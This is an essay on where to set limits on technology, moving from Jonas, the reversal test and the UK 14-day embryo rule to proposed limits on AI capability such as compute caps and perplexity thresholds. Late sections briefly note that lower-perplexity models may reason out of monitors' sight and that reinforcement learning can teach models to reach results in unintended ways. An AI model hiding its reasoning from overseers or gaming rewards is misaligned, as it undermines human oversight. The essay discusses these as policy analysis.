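Jonas wanted his imperative to bind even people who didn't care about the future, so he tried to derive it from the nature of living things. A stone stays a stone without doing anything, but a living cell must keep taking in food or die. He inferred that living things have purposes, and considered it self-evident that a world with purposes is better than one without any. Only human beings can take responsibility for the purposes of other creatures, so he concluded that there ought always to be human beings.

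The usual objection is that what organisms do can't establish what people ought to do. A tuberculosis bacterium also works to stay alive, and no doctor thinks she should help it. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (Philosophy World Democracy, 2021) reports Jonas's reply that the idea of a nature without values is itself a metaphysical assumption. That is true, but it leaves each side with an assumption the other can reject. In an endnote that Dinneen discusses, Jonas conceded that his starting point takes advantage of a preference his readers probably already have.

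*On the Outcry of Mute Things* adds that the appeal to nature may achieve nothing. Jonas looked to nature because he thought a moral rule needs some authority beyond the human will. But one can then ask what gives nature its authority. If nature needs no further backing, perhaps ethics doesn't either.

Most of the prohibition can be justified without Jonas's biological argument. A technology that ended humanity would kill everyone alive at the time, and almost every moral theory forbids killing people for the sake of an improvement they didn't agree to. Jonas needs a further argument only for cases where nobody alive would be harmed, for instance if everyone freely decided to have no children. Critics say that people who never exist can't have rights. Jonas answered, according to the Claremont Review of Books, that parents have duties to a baby who can give them nothing in return. But the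 baby already exists, so the comparison gives more support to a duty to look after the next generation than to a duty to make sure there is one.

### Tyranny and noble lies

Jonas doubted that democracies would protect future generations, who have no vote. The unborn have no lobby, he wrote in 1972, and by the time they can complain, the people responsible will be dead. In the 1979 book he asked whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might do better than a democracy at making people consume less. He admired the willingness to sacrifice that Marxism could inspire. He also considered whether rulers might need what Plato called a noble lie, a falsehood told for the public good. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside, among others, concluded that Jonas's reasoning leads to *eco-authoritarianism*, the view that only an undemocratic government can prevent ecological disaster.

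Dinneen thinks that Jonas described tyranny to frighten his readers into restraining themselves before anyone had to force them. Some passages support this. Jonas preferred a solution people chose freely to one forced on them, and hoped that ordinary people might be able to bear the grim truth. He also criticised communist governments for worshipping technology as much as capitalists did. But Dinneen also quotes him as saying that where rulers can't achieve equality, "it must look that way", which reads more like advice to rulers than a warning against them.

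Tyranny is a poor way to apply Jonas's rule, whatever he intended. The rule applies only to well-grounded forecasts, and people cannot check a forecast's grounds when their government lies to them. The Soviet government could order restraint on a scale no democracy could match, but it could also hide its germ-weapons programme from the world. Coronel Tarancón offers a better way to use fear. If scientists give people a realistic picture of a catastrophe, people may accept restrictions they would otherwise refuse, because the restrictions will look like the lesser evil. Rulers who want emergency powers for other purposes could exploit the same fear, which is a reason to let independent scientists challenge that picture.

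### How long the duty lasts

Jonas's argument doesn't apply to most improvements, because they don't threaten humanity's existence or essence. He was not opposed to science or technology. Where the argument does apply, it forbids a wager, and people may be able to get the same benefit without one. If the breeders could show that their microbe dies without a nutrient found only in their laboratory's fertiliser, farmers could use the microbe and stop whenever they liked, so the reason for refusing it would disappear. So when humanity's existence is in danger, Jonas's argument usually supports a conditional limit, which lasts until people know enough to remove the danger. This reading fits his description of restraint as second best to wisdom.

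But Jonas also wrote "never", and no research can reduce a risk to exactly zero. If he meant this literally, the delay would be permanent. The requirement that forecasts be well grounded avoids this problem, because a danger that scientists have good reason to dismiss no longer counts, but Jonas didn't say how good the reason has to be.

The argument supports a permanent limit only when a technology would destroy something essential by working as its makers intended. For example, no safety test could justify lifting a limit on a drug that reliably took away people's ability to decide for themselves. The case for such a limit depends on a sound account of what is essential.

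A conditional limit may last a very long time, depending on what people need to find out. During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Rendall mentions a figure of about three chances in a million and thinks that even this deserved serious attention. Given the world's population at the time, it would have meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. The physicists calculated that the burning air would lose energy too fast for the fire to spread, and they tested the bomb in July 1945. They had no comparable way to calculate what governments would do with thousands of such bombs over the following century, and nobody has found one since.

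## Why stop here and not somewhere else

Jonas's rule covers only a few technologies, and anyone who wants to limit the others has to defend a particular stopping point. A popular choice is the current level. Many people who would refuse even the first version of the sleep drug would also refuse a drug that made them need nine hours instead of eight. They may have good reasons for both refusals, or they may prefer eight hours only because they are used to it.

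### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check for *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. If someone thinks that both more and less of some quality would be bad overall, she has to explain why people couldn't improve matters by changing it in either direction. If she can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect her of this bias.

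A quality such as intelligence could have many levels, and only a few of them can be better than the levels just above and below. The test relies on the fact that it would be surprising if the present level, which nobody chose, happened to be one of those few. The argument is weaker where people have already adjusted the level. A county that tried speed limits of 90 and 110, disliked the results and settled on 100 has a reason to prefer 100.

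To show that the bias is common, Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent kept the less reliable service and 5.8 per cent wanted the better one. Some customers may have adapted sensibly to their service, for instance by buying a generator, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

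Someone who opposes a change in either direction fails the test and owes an explanation, but failing doesn't prove that more would be better. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less decisive about large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to include a best one. For example, someone may be right that people shouldn't be ten times as clever, even if they can't explain why people shouldn't be slightly cleverer.

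The novelist who wanted the sleep drug to stop at four hours passes the test. She thinks that people now sleep too much, so she isn't just defending what she is used to. But she still needs a reason for choosing four hours over three.

### Four answers and a poisoned reservoir

Bostrom and Ord take the example of a safe, affordable treatment that raises intelligence and consider four reasons why the present level might be worth keeping.

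- **Evolution may have found the best level.** This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not they make life better, and conditions have changed. Bigger brains need more food, which was once scarce, and bigger heads made birth more dangerous before there were caesareans.
- **Changing may cost too much.** Making everyone taller, for example, would mean new vehicles and buildings as well as longer beds, with no obvious benefit. Schools would also have to adapt to cleverer children, but they would pay that cost once and the benefits would continue.
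- **Changing may be too risky.** Bostrom and Ord reply that the surprises may be good ones. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, the small-brained relatives of early humans, could not have foreseen literature or music when debating whether to become more intelligent. The example is less reassuring than it sounds, since no australopithecines are left to enjoy either.
- **The benefits may go to somebody else.** A very large change might turn a person into a different person, which would do the original one no good. Bostrom and Ord answer that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

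The fourth answer concerns who benefits, which is separate from whether the benefits are shared fairly. If only rich people could afford the treatment, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. Someone who says no has to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is best for everyone else. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that an egalitarian has a good reply in one case. If a person of average means becomes either cleverer or less clever, society becomes less equal, so her present level is best for equality.

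They then add a *double reversal test*. Suppose a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the drinking water, and nobody can remove it or find another source. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become cleverer than ever. Hardly anyone would poison the reservoir to prevent this. But then, the argument goes, people must think it good to have both the therapy and clean water, so they have a strong reason to take the therapy even if the water is never contaminated.

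The story is persuasive because keeping things as they are can mean either staying at the same level of intelligence or not interfering. In ordinary life the two go together, but in the story people have to choose between them. The argument also works against some changes. For example, if people had taken growth hormone to offset something that was making them shorter, they might well stop taking it once the cause had gone.

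The two decisions still differ in what people know about the therapy's safety. When the water clears, people have had the therapy for years and know that it does them no harm, whereas people who had clean water all along would be taking it for the first time. Bostrom and Ord remove this difference by assuming the therapy is safe, which nobody can assume about a real one. They also allow that someone who thinks doing harm is worse than withholding a benefit may see a moral difference between poisoning a reservoir and declining a treatment.

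### Keeping what is already good

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could replace it, so people could keep what they have without claiming it was the best possible. Suppose a town could take down its old stone bridge and use the stone to build a more beautiful one. The townspeople might value the old bridge as the particular thing it is, or because of its connection with them, and either would be a reason to keep it. Cohen also thought people have to accept some things as given.

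This answers the reversal test directly, since Cohen never says that the old bridge is better. A critic can reply that he has taken the bias the test was designed to detect and called it a principle. Several philosophers have tried to explain his examples without that bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants the best results can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. A new bridge, however handsome, can't match the historical significance of one that has stood for four hundred years. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to the things in their lives and find it painful to lose them. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) holds that certain features of a thing are themselves reasons to conserve it, which avoids favouring it merely because it exists.

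None of these accounts sets a threshold for how much better a replacement must be before people should accept it. *Finding Oneself in the Other* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) notes that Cohen's bias is not absolute, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him declining to say how much weight it should have against other considerations.

For a limit on technology, the bigger problem is that Cohen's claim protects particular things, not levels of capability. A surgeon who fits a sharper artificial lens destroys nothing that anyone cherished. The claim applies best where a new technology displaces something valuable, as cars displaced the walkable town. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, ask whether the claim also gives people a new reason to object to enhancing themselves. It might, if a treatment removed something they value,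 such as the capacity to grieve. But learning Greek improves a person's mind, and nobody says it destroys the old one, so a modest improvement in memory seems harmless too.

What Cohen's view protects also changes over time. Once most people drive and the shops have moved to the ring road, a follower of Cohen has some reason to defend the ring road. On Quigley's account, children who grow up beside it will be attached to it. Cohen gives people a reason to hesitate before every replacement, but he doesn't identify a level of technology at which they should stop for good.

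### A little better but not too much

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar wants people to stop at a level above the present one. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he accepted moderate enhancement but rejected radical enhancement, meaning raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. He passes the reversal test because he thinks a little more enhancement would be good.

Agar's main argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre between goods that a person can get in many ways and goods that come only from a particular activity. A marathon runner may win money, which is the first kind, and she also learns to pace herself and to keep going when her legs hurt, which is the second. Better training helps her get more of both kinds of good. If doctors rebuilt her so that she could finish in ten minutes without getting tired, she might win every prize,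 but she would have lost most of what made running a marathon worthwhile. Agar thought people value abilities partly by human standards, so a much greater ability can be worth less to them.

Agar's argument gives us a reason to stop somewhere, but it has a gap. An enhanced runner might take up a new activity that nobody alive can imagine and find it as absorbing as we find marathons. Agar can reply that people now have no reason to want goods they can't recognise. But they may come to value those goods later, as a child who hates opera may one day be glad that someone took her.

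The other gap is that the line moves, because "currently possible" means something different in each generation. Suppose every generation improved its memory by 10 per cent, which its parents would consider moderate. After 25 generations people would have nearly eleven times as much memory (1.1^25 ≈ 10.8), without anyone having taken a radical step. To prevent this, Agar would have to make one generation's standards binding on all the others, and then explain why it should be ours.

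Agar's argument also applies only to changes in people. When the result is what matters, as with a cure or a discovery, he thought people could usually get it by improving their tools. An astronomer who wants to see further can build a bigger telescope instead of altering her eyes. So his case against radically enhancing people is, if anything, a case for building more powerful machines.

### Gifts and mastery

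Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, argued against enhancing people in a 2004 magazine essay, "The Case against Perfection", and later in a book of the same name. He objected less to the effects of enhancement than to what he described as the drive behind it to master everything, including one's own children. He thought parents should appreciate a child as a gift and be "open to the unbidden", a phrase he took from the theologian William May. He also feared that people who had designed their talents would feel they owed nothing to those with fewer, since people help the unfortunate more willingly when they know that their own success was partly luck.

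Bostrom and Ord say Sandel may pass the reversal test, because he seems to think parents already control their children too much. He would therefore welcome a change in the other direction, towards less coaching and fewer tutors.

Sandel's idea of a gift gives parents a reason for restraint, but it doesn't show them where to stop. He supports medicine because it restores normal health and lets a child's own abilities develop. This puts his line between curing and enhancing, a distinction that John Harris's example of vaccines challenges. The attitude he dislikes, the desire for mastery, also doesn't always accompany the technology. One mother may give her son a memory drug because she wants him to enjoy school, and love him no less if it fails. Another may never use a drug but make her daughter practise the piano for six hours a day. The philosopher Frances Kamm raised a similar objection,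 that people can want an enhancement for the good it does without wanting mastery. Sandel's argument might persuade the second mother to relax, but it would be hard to turn into a law because inspectors couldn't measure a parent's gratitude as they could a drug dose.

### When every step is small

Opponents of limits can also argue that every line is arbitrary. If driving at 100 kilometres an hour is acceptable, then so is driving at 101, since nobody can tell the difference. The same reasoning then allows 102, and eventually 200.

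The argument treats a small harm as if it were no harm. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so that

d = v² / (2a),

where v is the speed and a is how sharply the brakes slow the car. With good brakes on a dry road, a is about 7 metres per second squared. A car then needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour, and 56 from 101. One more metre rarely matters. But at 150 the car needs 124 metres, and a child standing 100 metres away would be hit. Fifty steps that each looked harmless have more than doubled the distance.

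So a limit can be reasonable even if its exact position is arbitrary, because there can be a good reason to have a limit when several positions would do equally well. A parliament that sets the voting age at 18 can't point to anything that happens to people on their eighteenth birthday, and 17 or 19 would probably work too. It still has good reason to exclude six-year-olds, and to use a birthday instead of judging each person's maturity, because individual assessments can be abused. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, which would have been harder to do with a birth certificate.

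Reasons of this sort narrow the choice to a range, and people then have to pick a point within it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how they can do so even when they can't talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two had not agreed on a place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Both choices were conspicuous, though no better than the alternatives, and each person expected the other to think of them too. Such a choice is called a *focal point*.

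Schelling applied the idea to war. Two enemies may both follow a rule of "no gas" without negotiating it, but a rule of "some gas" would leave them guessing how much, where and against whom. Once one side has used a little, neither knows where the other will stop. A line at a conspicuous place therefore works better in practice than one a short distance away, because people can remember it, can see when somebody has crossed it, and have less reason to fear that a small concession will be followed by another.

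A focal point can justify choosing a round number or a visible landmark within a reasonable range, but it can't show that the range is reasonable. Zero is usually the most conspicuous number, so people who rely on focal points alone may ban something entirely when a moderate amount would do more good.

### Fourteen days

British law on embryo research is a useful test of these ideas because people argued over where to set the limit before anyone could reach it, and are arguing again now that laboratories have. The first baby conceived by IVF, or fertilisation in a laboratory, was born in 1978. The next year, an American government advisory board proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* remarks that this seemed more than enough time for research, since scientists still struggled to keep embryos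 alive at all.

Britain appointed its own committee in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984) adopted the same limit, although some members wrote formal dissents on embryo research and surrogacy. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) identifies two considerations behind the committee's choice: the ability to feel pain and the point at which an embryo becomes a definite individual.

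At about day 14 or 15, a band of cells called the *primitive streak* appears, and the body begins to take shape from it. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that until then an embryo can split into twins, or merge with another embryo and become a single child, so it is hard to say that an earlier embryo is already one particular person.

The two considerations support different dates. A 14-day embryo has no nerve cells, and most scientists think a fetus can't feel pain for at least another two months, so concern about pain would allow a much later line. The end of twinning happens close to day 14, but it is less clear why it should matter so much. An embryo that can still split may already be one individual, just as a flatworm is certainly one animal even though both halves may live if it is cut in two.

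People with the firmest views would not have chosen 14 days either. Someone who believes that an embryo has full moral status from conception would forbid the research, while someone who sees only a cluster of cells would see no need for the rule. Many people instead believe that an embryo comes to matter more as it develops, a view that *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* calls gradualist. Gradualists have a reason to want a limit but no obvious date for it. The committee itself said that an embryo does not suddenly acquire moral status on day 14.

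The line was still a good focal point, because scientists can see the primitive streak and days are easy to count. Warnock said much later, in an interview quoted by BioEdge, that her proposals got through Parliament only because they included a definite number of days. In 1990 Parliament made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory after the streak appears or for more than 14 days, whichever comes first.

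### From fourteen days to thirty

When the committee chose the limit, laboratories could keep embryos alive for only five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. For most of its history, the rule was therefore "a truly academic issue" (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). That changed in 2016, when teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for nearly two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both teams then stopped their experiments to respect the rule, which bound the British team by law and the American team only by custom.

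Proposals to extend the limit followed quickly. Harris suggested 21 days, according to BioEdge, and said the old limit reflected an outmoded system of values. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed research past 14 days from its list of prohibited work and recommended that reviewers consider each project separately. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days, according to the law firm Bristows, and in 2025 a group of scientists described in the journal *Nature* how the limit could be extended to 28 days.

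On 8 December 2026, after a long review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended that Britain raise its limit on embryo research to 30 days. The legal limit is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

The case for 28 days depends on what scientists need rather than on the embryo itself, which was the basis for 14 days. Scientists can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions, but only from about four weeks after fertilisation, so they know little about development between days 14 and 28. Greely wants a limit based on when embryos are crucial for research, which he puts at the first four or five weeks. This is a reason to stop there, because scientists would gain less from each further day once they had another source. But the Nuffield Council notes that donated tissue is hard to get even after 28 days, and if hospitals stopped providing it, the same argument would support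 a later limit, though nothing about the embryo had changed. The council's own figure of 30 days would give researchers more scope to study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes.

Counting days also works badly for *embryo models*, which scientists grow from stem cells and which increasingly resemble embryos. They aren't made by fertilising an egg, so there is no first day to count from. If the models become close enough copies, legislators will have to decide what the 14-day limit was meant to protect. Numerical limits on AI raise a similar difficulty, because a number is useful only to the extent that it tracks the purpose of the limit.

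### Whether the limit ever bound anyone

The bioethicist Anna Smajdor doubts that the 14-day rule was ever a moral limit. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that the rule forbade something nobody could do, and that scientists began to ask for an extension when they thought they could. She suspects it was a symbol, meant to assure the public some things were off limits. She adds that the people who promise benefits from longer experiments are the scientists who would conduct them, and that earlier promises of cures from embryo research now look exaggerated.

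Her account fits the first 26 years after Parliament acted, but it fits the next ten less well. The Nuffield Council thinks that for most of those ten years scientists could probably have kept embryos alive past day 14, but British law has stopped them. In 2017, when scientists had just become able to reach the limit, the council held a workshop on whether to move it and found no strong grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer experiments. If the ability to pass the limit had been enough reason to move it, the council would have recommended a change then.

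The case for moving the limit also depends on whether anything relevant besides laboratory capability has changed since 1984. Twinning still ends at about the same time, and embryos' capacity to feel is the same. But the committee never had to weigh its reasons against the benefits of research in the third and fourth weeks, because such research was not yet possible. A compromise that left out one side's main interest is worth reopening once that interest is at stake. Public opinion may also have changed. In a 2017 poll of 1,740 British people, which the council cites, 48 per cent favoured an extension to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep the present rule and 10 per cent wanted to ban the research entirely.

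People who want to keep the 14-day limit can pass the reversal test, though not easily. If they wouldn't prefer a limit of 10 days, they have to say what is special about 14. They can point to the end of twinning, and to the harm of moving a line that the public has learned to trust. The next line may be weaker, since people who have seen 14 become 30 will more easily imagine 30 becoming 45. Defenders of revision answer that a limit can be a point where scientists stop while everyone else considers whether to let them continue. That would make the 14-day limit conditional, though Parliament never wrote down the conditions.

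Smajdor's suspicion has some force against the new proposal too. Parliament chose 14 days when laboratories could keep embryos alive for about six, and the council has proposed 30 when they can do so for about 14. If each limit is set well beyond what anyone can do and replaced soon after somebody reaches it, it never restricts research for long. The council's plan partly avoids this problem. Each team that wants to go past 14 days would have to justify a limit for its own project, and the regulator would make that limit a condition of the licence. A team with permission to study the heart until day 22 would have to stop then, even if its embryos were still alive.

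## What a limit on AI capability would measure

Inspectors can enforce a 14-day limit on embryo research because anyone can count days. AI capability has no comparable unit. One model may write better proofs than another but worse poetry, and either may improve with more time to work. A limit on capability therefore has to measure something correlated with it. People have proposed counting the operations used to train a model, looking for a dangerous combination of traits, scoring how well a model predicts text, and making developers wait between models. One company has tried to leave a single skill out of a model.

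A good measure would be clear enough for two inspectors to reach the same answer. It would also rise and fall with the harm people fear, so that a developer could not lower the number without reducing the danger.

### Counting operations

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed capping the computation used to train a model at 10^27 FLOP and the computation used to run one at 10^20 FLOP per second. He wants the training cap to keep AI from becoming too powerful and the running cap to keep it from working too fast.

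Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 100 trillion tokens (10^14) therefore takes about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre's cap would permit that model, but not one of the same size trained on twice as much text, which would take about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

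Running a model takes only two operations per parameter per token. At 10^20 FLOP per second, a trillion-parameter model could in principle produce 50 million tokens a second, about as much text as nine million people could read in that time. A cluster working at that rate would reach the training cap in 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

Compute is a more practical measure than capability because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Very large runs also need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain. He would also build limits into the chips, much as phone makers build in security features.

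But a fixed compute cap loosens as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP would, after two years, admit models that would need 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms. A government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to cut the cap to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the fixed cap would after two years admit models that would need 9 × 10^27 FLOP today.

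Anthropic's figures suggest that the cap is already loose. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models used less than a tenth of the compute Aguirre would allow, and they fall below the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53, which is also 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan added that outsiders have typically overestimated Claude's training compute, so efficiency estimates that rely on outside figures may be too low.

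On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) pointed out that the figure includes the training after a model's first stage, and called it bad news for international agreements based on monitoring compute. If a developer can reach the frontier with a fairly small cluster, governments would have to watch many more clusters. Another user replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26.

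Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to run the experiments that make algorithms more efficient. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, therefore favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research and development. That would slow the discovery of better algorithms, which a cap on single training runs does not do. But a company could try to pass off experiments as work for customers, so inspectors would need to know what its chips were doing as well as how many it had.

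### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre uses criteria besides compute. He thinks the systems to avoid are those that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks), and intelligence (being good at cognitive work).

Many useful systems are strong in only one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program plays better than any person but can do nothing else. A driverless car acts on its own within a narrow job. An assistant that drafts letters, contracts and computer code is general and fairly intelligent, but it is less dangerous if a person has to start and check each task. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and wants developers to build more of them. A system that matched or exceeded the best humans in all three traits could replace people wholesale, and he thinks nobody could reliably control it.

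This limit would apply to a dangerous system however little compute it required, so better algorithms would not undermine the limit. It also targets the harm more directly. A hospital could still use a program with superhuman skill at reading scans, because that skill alone would not fall under a limit on the combination.

Aguirre would enforce the limit partly through *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from these claims. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei prefers to base liability on fault. The choice matters here because under strict liability a court would have to decide whether a system had too much of all three traits, and a company might owe billions if its system had slightly more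 than the court allowed.

Courts would find it hard to apply a limit on traits such as autonomy, because each comes in degrees and none has an agreed unit. A company could also make a system look less autonomous by having an employee approve every step. An employee who has to approve 400 steps an hour has nine seconds for each and will probably read few of them.

Customers can add autonomy too. A programmer can write a short program that gives a chatbot a goal, carries out the commands it produces, and feeds it the results. The chatbot then works alone for hours, even though its developer hasn't changed the model. A law that applied only to the model would miss this, but extending it to every use would mean enforcing it in thousands of offices.

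Aguirre allows that humanity might choose to build more powerful and independent systems once it knows how to do so safely. His limit is therefore conditional, even though he describes it as closing a gate.

### How far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman proposed a limit that compares AI with people. Downes quotes the proposal's two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

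According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as human abilities grow and as safety methods improve. The limits therefore depend on whose abilities set the standard, which might be those of an average adult, the best expert in a field, or a team of experts with AI assistants. If the standard is the team, each better assistant raises it and so permits a still better AI, which means the limit might never stop AI development.

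OpenAI's first threshold is more definite because it would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A model could be far better than any person at chemistry and remain below that threshold, as long as people could follow and check its work. But OpenAI has not defined the threshold numerically or said who would enforce it, and Constantin adds that the proposal does not specify what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

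OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mostly harness what this process produces. On this view, anyone tracking AI should track how well models predict, which perplexity measures.

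### What perplexity counts

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the next three tokens of a text turn out to be ones to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, because the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. For n tokens,

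perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called log-perplexity or *loss*, and a lower figure means better prediction.

Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that OpenAI measured its models on code it had kept out of their training. The first and last columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two are conversions of the scores, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers normally do.

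| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that did groundbreaking mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. So a government that set a limit at 0.70 today would have to guess what a model at 0.71 could do.

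Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model is more intelligent than people. An IQ score compares a person with other people, but no perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence. People can take the same test by guessing the next token, but Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models did better. If the limit only barred AI from beating humans at this task, developers crossed it years ago with systems that nobody considered superintelligent. To relate perplexity to human ability, OpenAI would need a second set of tests showing, for instance, the perplexity at which human monitors begin to miss what a model is doing.

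*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects some evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

A limit on perplexity would also capture much of the progress that a compute cap misses. When a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model with the same chips, the compute total stays the same but perplexity usually falls.

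### What perplexity misses

Developers train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does this. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for doing tasks well, such as solving a science problem or writing a working program. Perplexity does not measure how much the model improves at these tasks during reinforcement learning.

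oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the figures he used to show how much this matters. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The ranking can even reverse. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 against 149. A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

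Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. At that rate, a company that would otherwise have gained ten points in a year would still gain about five under a cap. Ivanov warned that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models. It might also understate progress under a real cap, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

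Kaplan thinks this greater reliance on reinforcement learning could itself make development riskier, according to oaoage. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to get them in ways its developers did not want. A perplexity cap could therefore slow AI development while pushing developers toward a riskier training method.

Loss per token is also easy to change without making a model any better or worse at prediction. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 characters of code, and both models predict it equally well, with a total loss of 200. The first company's software splits the code into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.8. The second company's software splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its loss per token is 1.0. If a limit forbade any loss per token below 0.9, only the first company would have to stop. Inspectors could solve this particular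 problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, which gives 0.2 for both.

Differences in the test material are harder to remove. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Inspectors could give every company the same secret text, but a company whose training data happened to resemble that text would get a lower loss than an equally capable rival. A company near the limit could also train less on that sort of text to keep its loss high.

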